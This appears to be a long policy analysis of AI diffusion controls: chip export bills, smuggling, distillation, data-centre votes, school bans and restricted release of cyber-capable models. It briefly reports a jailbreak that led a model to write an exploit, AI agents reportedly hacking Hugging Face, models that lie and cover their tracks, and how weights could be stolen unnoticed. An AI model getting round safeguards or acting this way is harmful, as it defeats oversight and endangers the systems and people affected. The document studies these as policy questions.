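In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing tougher controls into law. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval was needed, had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act still needed a final vote.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one step above the H200. It also has provisions against remote use, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose the controls on their companies whatever the outcome. An earlier version would have stopped those companies from servicing machines already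 in China, but the current one would only require them to get permission.

The Chip Security Act would require either that exported chips can report their location or that inventories are checked in some other way. Nvidia and other companies had objected that such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On the Monday before Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out its chips to install software that can track them.

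### The routes that remain

Even perfectly enforced chip controls would leave several ways for capabilities to spread, and smugglers evade the current ones. In a typical scheme, a company in a country with looser controls orders servers as if for its own use, then ships them to China under false papers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no records of successful smuggling. The median is almost three times the Framework's three-year allocation for a friendly country. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* noted that B300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, had been found in a data centre used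 by China Telecom.

Distillation requires only a customer account with the stronger model's provider. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation and credited changes to the model's design.

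The American companies' countermeasures seem to be working, at least in part. People familiar with the two Chinese companies said that better safeguards had slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. But Moonshot also responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. Blocking distillation protects a developer's own model, but capabilities can still spread through any less careful company with a model worth copying.

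Distillation and chips matter at different stages of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" ("superintelligence") to mean AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that developers mainly use other models' answers in post-training, which refines a model's existing capabilities. A new flagship first needs a large pretraining run, and nothing can substitute for chips at that stage. Blocking distillation should therefore soon delay intermediate updates, and the limits on rented chips should later delay the next generation.

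Theft would give a rival the whole model. If a closed model takes up about one terabyte, as the top open models do, a thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 22 hours. Even at 63 kilobytes a second, slow enough to escape notice in a busy data centre, the copy would take only six months. Barnett adds that thieves could compress the weights, and that training leaves copies on many machines, any of which could be targeted. No such theft was publicly known by December 2025, but a careful thief would leave no public record.

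Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it. Chip controls can affect when such models become available, because Chinese companies, including Moonshot, have published some of the strongest ones. If the controls delay a model whose weights Moonshot would have published, everyone who relies on downloads has to wait, including terrorist groups unknown to licensing officers. This may be the most direct way that chip controls aimed at China reduce catastrophic misuse, but this benefit disappears if another company publishes an equally capable model first.

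Training a model to a given ability also takes less computing each year. At 40% of full speed, the 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without a licence perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would have needed two years to train GPT-4 with the methods of its time. The low end of the estimates that Barnett cites is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ability threefold each year. If that rate has held since GPT-4, the same chips could now train a model as capable in about two weeks. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was late, and says the 750-billion-parameter model matches models three or four times as large.

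### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It combined many test results into one score for each model and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American record. In October 2025, it had used a similar method to estimate that the best open-weight models were about 3 months behind the best models overall. That earlier figure includes American open-weight models and excludes closed Chinese ones.

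Both estimates probably understate the gap for dangerous uses. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI also had to compare public models, which American companies use internally before release. If that internal stage lasts between six weeks and six months, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-4, a Chinese company that matches a public model seven months after its release does so 8 to 13 months after the American developer could first use it. Chinese developers also have an internal stage, so the true gap is smaller than that.

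The November rule could widen the gap. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, and its next flagship might now arrive around the middle of 2027. Suppose each new model is L months behind the frontier when it comes out, and that the company releases one every T months. Its best model is then, on average,

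L + T/2

months behind. Doubling T from 6 to 12 adds three months to the average and six to the worst case, just before a new release. If the models themselves also come out further behind because of the shortage, L rises too. For China as a whole the effect would be smaller, since other companies can release models while Moonshot is training.

These delays are mostly forecasts from unnamed people who know the companies. Operators that served Chinese customers before the rule have until February to get licences, and officials may grant some. The clearest measured delay so far is Z.AI's missed date in November, which had more to do with distillation than with chips.

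### Whether denial backfires

Opponents of chip controls argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Moonshot's case is some direct evidence for this. The company preferred to rent Nvidia chips abroad until the new rule threatened its supply. It then cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, looked for computing power in Europe, and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it could train on their processors.

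A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they cannot quickly make more chips when orders surge. In the spring McGuire had made a similar point about the rest of the world, which he thought would have no AI chips at all without American ones.

The answer may change over several years. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western ones. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but expects the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions later.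 Developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start, so the controls do the most harm to companies that stayed with Nvidia.

Denial therefore seems to delay Chinese developers by months now, while encouraging investment that could free them from American supply in some years' time. Whether that is a good trade depends on when the advantage matters most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028 should accept it readily, while someone who expects decades of ordinary competition should worry more about losing Chinese customers and the influence that comes from supplying them.

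Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them would keep Chinese developers dependent on imported chips for longer, but it would also let them build stronger models in the meantime. The January rule on H200 sales was a step toward this approach, and the AI Overwatch Act would partly reverse it.

### Keeping a halt possible

Most of this argument is about who leads. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett gives a different reason to limit spread, and it makes the strongest case that diffusion rules bear on the risk of human extinction. Governments may one day conclude that building more capable AI is too dangerous to continue. They could stop it only if they knew where the chips were and if training dangerous models still took a large cluster. Both conditions mostly hold today, but the spread of chips, methods and weights is eroding them.

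The halt Barnett describes would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. States would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rivals check that they had done so. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous. Barnett sorts the ways of losing the option to halt by how hard they are to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them, and with great effort governments might recover hidden chips. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget a better algorithm.

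We can roughly estimate what limiting the spread of chips would buy. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes N chips today, that someone has hidden n chips from the inspectors, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of g each year. The hidden cluster can train that model, in the same number of weeks, after

t = ln(N/n) / ln(g)

years. The table takes N as 100,000. The last column assumes that restrictions on research have slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

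| Hidden chips | g = 60 | g = 3 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 14 months | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| 7,500 | 8 months | 2.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 75,000 | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |

Limiting spread looks more valuable during a halt than in a race. The controls on China seem to delay its developers by months, but the leaders use those months to move further ahead, so the most dangerous model arrives no later. During a halt, the leaders have stopped too, so keeping the largest hidden cluster to 750 chips instead of 75,000 postpones the danger by more than four years at the slower historical rate of progress. If smugglers really moved 140,000 chips in a single year, putting even half of them in one unmonitored place would leave very little time before the danger arrived.

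The plan is weakest if progress is fast. At the fastest estimated rate in the table, even excellent control over chips gives governments just over a year. Restrictions on research would help more, but they are harder to enforce and would meet more resistance. They would also fail if AI systems took over the research, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but not a model running on a private server. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much spread is too much, and so recommends acting early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much any single rule contributes.

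Recent American policy only partly serves this purpose. The Chip Security Act would create the location checks that Barnett recommends, and the Match Act would help keep chipmaking in a few hands. The November rule is harder to judge. It makes data centres identify their customers, which is information inspectors would need. But Barnett wants governments to favour remote access over selling chips to many small buyers, since rented chips stay in large buildings that officials can find. A Chinese developer that trains on Nvidia chips in Malaysia is within reach of American law. If the rule drives it to Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States can no longer monitor that work, and a halt would depend entirely on whether Beijing was willing to admit inspectors.

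Barnett imagines a halt in which the United States and China reach an agreement and each brings in its allies, so China would have to agree in any case. Controls on China might give the United States something to offer, or they might persuade Chinese leaders that any American proposal to stop is another attempt to hold China back.

No American export rule stops a US company from publishing a frontier model's weights, or from training a dangerous model and keeping it. Barnett considers the resulting losses almost impossible to reverse. Deleting the model would not undo the loss, because no known method can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

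## 2023 to 2026: limits on use driven by jobs, schools and data centres

Limits on the domestic use of AI, which export controls do not restrict, came from the European Union, American states and school districts, trade unions and, in November 2026, voters in dozens of towns. Most backers wanted to protect civil rights, pupils or wages, or to keep electricity bills down, and few claimed to be preventing a catastrophe.

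### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these limits. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including those in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. An employer may still use AI to sort job applications, but the supplier must manage the system's risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, these requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The EU also says it wants to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, so it does not see the Act as a way to slow adoption.

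The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the amending regulation took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The EU delayed the obligations because the technical standards companies needed for compliance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The obligations have therefore had no measurable effect on adoption, except through whatever companies did to prepare for them.

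The postponement may even speed up some risky uses, because systems sold before the rules apply are largely exempt. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might escape the rules indefinitely unless its maker substantially altered it. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies had the most reason to rush out their riskiest systems, since those carry the heaviest obligations. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption has the opposite order, with the most dangerous uses coming last. The exemption should matter less for software that is redesigned every few months, because a significant change brings a system under the Act.

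Some critics think the EU conceded too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

The EU tightened one part of the Act by banning the sale and use of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. But companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate and manipulate images. The high-risk rules also apply to particular uses, not to capabilities.

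The Act's rules for high-risk uses address one route to catastrophe. These uses include critical infrastructure, and an AI system that controls part of a power grid could do great damage if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. Requirements for robustness and human oversight make that less likely. They would not help if the danger began inside a laboratory, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a developer using its own model to write research code.

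### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year ban on pupils' use of generative AI from nursery classes to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 older students can take part in supervised trials, some of which allow only 15 or 20 minutes of use a week. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and there are exceptions for pupils who have disabilities, are learning English or are on career programmes such as computer science.

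Los Angeles followed on the same day with a block for all students, about 378,000 according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Before then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive (2026). The decision surprised Kelly Gonez, who chaired the school board's committee on AI, though she told LAist that she largely agreed with it.

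Both bans grew out of parents' worries about technology in schools. In March, New York had proposed looser rules that left most decisions to teachers, but it dropped them after a backlash. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need human teachers and have to struggle with hard problems themselves. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), he said the only studies he had seen showing benefits for younger pupils came from companies that stood to profit.

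Neither city has measured the effect of its ban yet. New York has asked a group of parents, teachers, students and experts to report on it during the school year, but they may struggle to tell what the ban did. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that AI is technically very difficult to block because companies are building it into so many of the tools schools already use. The Los Angeles block covers the district's own devices, so a pupil can get round it at home with a phone. If test scores rise, the city's new limits on screen time could also be responsible.

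One supporter of New York's ban, state assembly member Jo Anne Simon, did connect it with loss of control. She cited a report on OpenAI by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as evidence that models learn to lie, cheat and cover their tracks. Such behaviour is a reason not to leave a child alone with a chatbot, but the ban does nothing to make models less deceptive.

### Human operators in driverless vehicles

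The most direct way to protect a job from automation is to require a person to do it. In 2023 and again in 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a trained human operator in every heavy self-driving truck, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy heavy trucks without a driver. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the department in August (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The union says that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026). This estimate comes from one side in a lawsuit and describes what might happen once driverless trucks are common.

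In September Newsom signed a weaker requirement. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that from July 2028, companies running driverless vehicles must follow rules on where their remote drivers are and what licences they hold, and must provide local technicians who can go to an incident. Unions supported the law, but its stated purpose was to stop driverless cars from blocking ambulances and fire engines, a problem federal regulators had called a clear pattern. The law will probably save few driving jobs. If one remote driver could look after ten trucks, a fleet would need a tenth as many drivers as it would with one in every cab.

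The law may do slightly more for safety than for employment. If one company's software drove thousands of lorries, a single fault or hack could stop food and fuel deliveries across a state. People who could take over the driving or clear the roads would limit the damage. This is a modest form of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The law does not affect who can obtain a dangerous model or how developers build the next one.

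### What the figures on work show

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. Brookings (2026) cites US Census Bureau data from February 2026, in which about 17.5% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, and a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which around 70% of firms used it. The two surveys sampled different firms and used different questions. The Census Bureau had also broadened its question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so part of the recent growth may come from the new wording. By December 2026 the Census figure had reached a quarter, according to Fortune. Gallup found in the third quarter that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day.

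Widespread use had not yet changed most firms much. In the survey of executives, respondents used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. About 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though most expected effects in the next three. Brookings also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no systematic relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its employment. These findings mostly predate the strongest models of 2026, so they are weaker evidence about the coming years than about the past.

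Labour's share of income has fallen further than one might expect from the job figures. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from producing the country's output. The year was on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which that share was below half.

AI might have contributed, but the figure cannot show how much. The share was already falling long before companies used chatbots, and it can fall without anyone losing a job. If total income grows by 4% in a year and pay by 3%, a share of 50% drops to

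50 × 1.03/1.04 ≈ 49.5%.

An investment boom that brings large profits to chipmakers could have this effect even if no employer had replaced a worker with AI, and limiting AI at work would not address that cause.

### The economic case for and against delay

The case for delay rests mainly on the speed of change. In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* (2025), the think tank Centre for Future Generations urged the EU to test its institutions against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, rather than the 20 to 25 years usually assumed. In that scenario, 10 to 17% of knowledge work would become automatable each year, instead of 2 to 2.5%. Even if employers automated only part of what they could, retraining schemes built for the slower rate would be far too small. Universities would be teaching degrees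 that had lost their value, and governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed benefits.

The think tank calls for preparation, not slower adoption, but delay would give governments more time to prepare. It would also give workers time to bargain while employers still need them. Hollywood's screenwriters did this in 2023, when they went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. How a delay ends matters as much as how long it lasts, because a one-year ban that stops on a fixed date moves all the job losses back by a year without spreading them out. Such a ban helps only if people use the year well.

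Opponents reply that delay has often led to job losses instead of preventing them. In *Don't Panic*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Higgins (2026) gives the example of the American car industry, whose unions resisted automation while German and Japanese factories automated faster and made cheaper cars. Foreign companies' share of the US market rose from 21.2% to 26.1% between 1979 and 1980, and American carmakers then had to automate to survive. Higgins warns that if the United States holds back AI to protect jobs, it could lose its lead in the whole economy, not just in one industry.

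The example is less reassuring for workers than for the industry. Employment in car manufacturing fell from a million in 1979 to 770,000 in 1982, and Higgins says it did not return to a million until 1998. Many of those who lost their jobs would have retired by then. Higgins acknowledges that a recession and demand for fuel-efficient cars also helped the foreign companies. The larger uncertainty is whether new work will again need people. In the 1980s American service industries added about 10 million jobs, most of which machines could not do. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI could also take the new jobs, so a factory worker who learned to code would find AI doing the coding.

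Delay also means going without whatever AI would have produced in the meantime, including medical advances. A September 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, listed cancer cures among the possible losses from an 18-month pause. If AI led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, getting it 18 months late would mean 150,000 more deaths. The loss depends heavily on what a rule restricts. A ban on chatbots in primary schools would not slow cancer research, but a limit on computing power might, because drug discovery and chatbots can run on the same chips.

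### Data centres

Limits on data centres differ from the other rules because developers use these buildings both to train models and to run them for customers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Other trackers' counts vary slightly.

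The measures ranged from pauses of 180 days to outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas community imposed a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common measure capped the electricity a new site could draw, usually at 25 megawatts. Critics question whether this threshold has any clear technical basis.

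Voters' reasons were mostly local. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people on the doorstep almost always brought up data centres and utility bills. Campaigners also complained about water use and air pollution, and wanted a say in what companies build near their homes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods that already had more than their share of industry. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describes a poll in which 55% of adults in Ohio opposed data centres in their communities. The poll found similar worries about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

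A 25-megawatt cap would keep out the largest training clusters. MultiState (2026) notes that many developers want bigger sites for training or inference. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*, which is 320 times the usual cap. But a site within the cap could still do a lot. If each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site could hold

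25,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 17,900 chips.

At 40% of full speed, they would take about a month to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations needed to train GPT-4. The cap would not hinder someone who only wanted to misuse a finished model.

The votes may also affect where companies build more than how much they build. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought that new projects might move to other states, and that slower construction would not necessarily reduce demand for AI computing. National Law Review adds that owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents, since they will face fewer new competitors. If projects moved abroad instead, governments that later wanted to monitor large training runs would have less control over the chips.

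A state-wide moratorium would have more force. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate halt to construction. Suppose that a halt cost a laboratory a quarter of its computing power, with no replacement elsewhere, and that the laboratory cut everything it does in proportion. By Gan's square-root rule for the speed of research, 18 months of development would then take

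18 ÷ √0.75 ≈ 20.8 months.

That is a delay of almost three months, and it requires a much larger cut than any town can impose. There would be no delay if the laboratory took the whole cut from its customers' share. So limits on data centres, unlike the rules on schools and trucks, can affect the development of dangerous models, but a local cap is a weak and uncertain way to do so.

### An alliance of economic grievance and fear

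For years, people who feared that AI could escape human control had little to do with people who disliked AI companies for other reasons. The writer Jasmine Sun described on ChinaTalk how this changed in the summer of 2026. Many on the left had suspected that talk of AI risk was a marketing trick, and had seen safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley group as the companies. Some safety researchers doubted that a mass movement would help, and argued about whether to work with politicians and broadcasters such as Sanders and Tucker Carlson.

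By August, anger about data centres was widespread, and news was spreading that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Sun thought the incident persuaded people because it had really happened, and because it was caused by a developer failing to control its agents rather than by a terrorist or other outsider. The economic and safety complaints were now both aimed at companies that seemed reckless and too powerful.

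On the same programme, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was less sure that the public cared much about the hack, and thought it was a very large jump from the hack to human extinction. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In an earlier poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Neither poll separates people who were thinking about loss of control from those who were thinking about their electricity bills.

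The two halves of the coalition need different rules. Sun expected most people to agree that the government should regulate and audit AI companies, but to have no opinion on whether outside evaluators should work inside laboratories or how much money the government's testing body should get. Politicians can therefore respond to public anger by acting on whatever is most visible, and a building site is much easier to see than a training run. Amy Acton, who won the race for governor of Ohio, supports a moratorium on data centres unless they pay all their utility costs and use only union labour. These conditions would not limit which models a company could train.

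## 2026: testing before release and limited access to the strongest models

Until 2026, American limits on the spread of AI applied mainly to chips. No federal law required developers to test a model before releasing it, and the government had never enforced its one control on model weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could break into much of the world's software. Chip controls could do little to limit its use, because an American company had already built it. Officials and companies began to argue about who should be able to use such a model and whether the government should test it before release.

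### The Mythos release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

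Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected similar abilities to reach less careful people soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could block attacks without blocking legitimate security work, since both begin with finding a flaw.

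By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The hard part was now confirming that each flaw was real, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and installing a repair.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, and that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. The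 public therefore got the model's general abilities but not its full hacking abilities. In October Anthropic opened three access tiers that security professionals could apply for, and moved its existing partners into one of them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order went further than the 2025 Framework, which controlled model weights but left companies free to sell access to their models through an API. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to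 consider whether they need to check nationality.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that all the models tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order did not keep these abilities from attackers, who could use Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw.

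The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later, it lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5, which had been unavailable to the public for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

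Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the order gave no details of the danger and did not come from a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that the same standard would stop almost every new model, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work.

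### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar programme. The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-5.5-Cyber for approved security teams on 7 May, a month after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly criticised the restricted release of Mythos. According to Claw Times, defenders could use the model to test in a controlled setting whether a flaw was exploitable, but it still refused to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. From June, individual users also needed a phishing-resistant login. Without one, an attacker could get round the vetting by stealing an approved user's account.

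On 26 June OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and did not want this process to become the norm, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and many defenders.

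### What a head start is worth

Limited access helps most when defenders can use the delay before wider release to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. Suppose a company makes software for hospitals. It uses a Mythos-class model to scan the code for possible flaws. Staff check which are real, write repairs and publish an update, which the hospitals then install. An attacker with the same model needs only one unrepaired flaw. If the model goes on sale to everyone at once, the attacker can exploit a flaw while the company is still checking its list.

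We can estimate how much a head start achieves. Suppose there are N flaws and defenders can repair r of them a month. They get access s months after the first announcement, users take i months to install each repair, and attackers get an equivalent model after L months. The number of flaws that defenders close in time is then

r × (L − s − i),

up to a maximum of N, and zero if the bracket is negative. The table takes N as 10,000, roughly what the Glasswing partners had found by June. It assumes that r is 1,000 and i is one month, figures chosen only for illustration.

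| Attackers get an equivalent model after | Flaws closed with access from the start | Flaws closed with access two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,000 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 9,000 |

On these assumptions, if attackers catch up in three months, an organisation that joined Project Glasswing in June gains nothing, and neither does one whose customers take three months to install updates. Slow installation can also temporarily increase the risk, because a published fix shows skilled attackers where the flaw was. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because attackers would not find every remaining flaw on their first day.

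Estimates of L vary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. But 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit flaws, while producing a third as much output. The head start ends when attackers can use an equivalent model without effective safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol did not end it, because OpenAI also limited access and added safeguards, but a Chinese model could. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* cites tests by Neo Research, an Asian safety group, that put the cyber abilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro three to six months behind the Western frontier.

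A few months can therefore prevent a great deal of harm if vendors work quickly, and a major cyberattack on power or water systems could be catastrophic. Defences against biological misuse can take years to build, so i would be longer than any plausible L unless preparations had begun well before the model existed.

### Who should test, and who can say no

Between June and July 2026 the White House, two AI companies and members of Congress put forward plans for testing frontier models.

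President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

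The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, so officials cannot use it to stop a release. Ten days later, they used export law to stop Fable 5. The order may do more good through its less prominent provisions on defence. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. In the formula, these measures would raise r and lower s for organisations that no AI company had chosen as partners.

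OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published a day after the order, proposes compulsory tests of the most capable models before their public release, but no power to block a release. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which would have to run the tests once it had enough staff and expertise. The tests would cover risks including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, and progress in automated AI R&D. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But the developer would make the final decision, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

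*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this rule is weakest when the evaluators are busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", and there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or self-improving AI. OpenAI wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress cancelled those laws before CAISI had working tests, California would lose rules that already apply and have no usable replacement.

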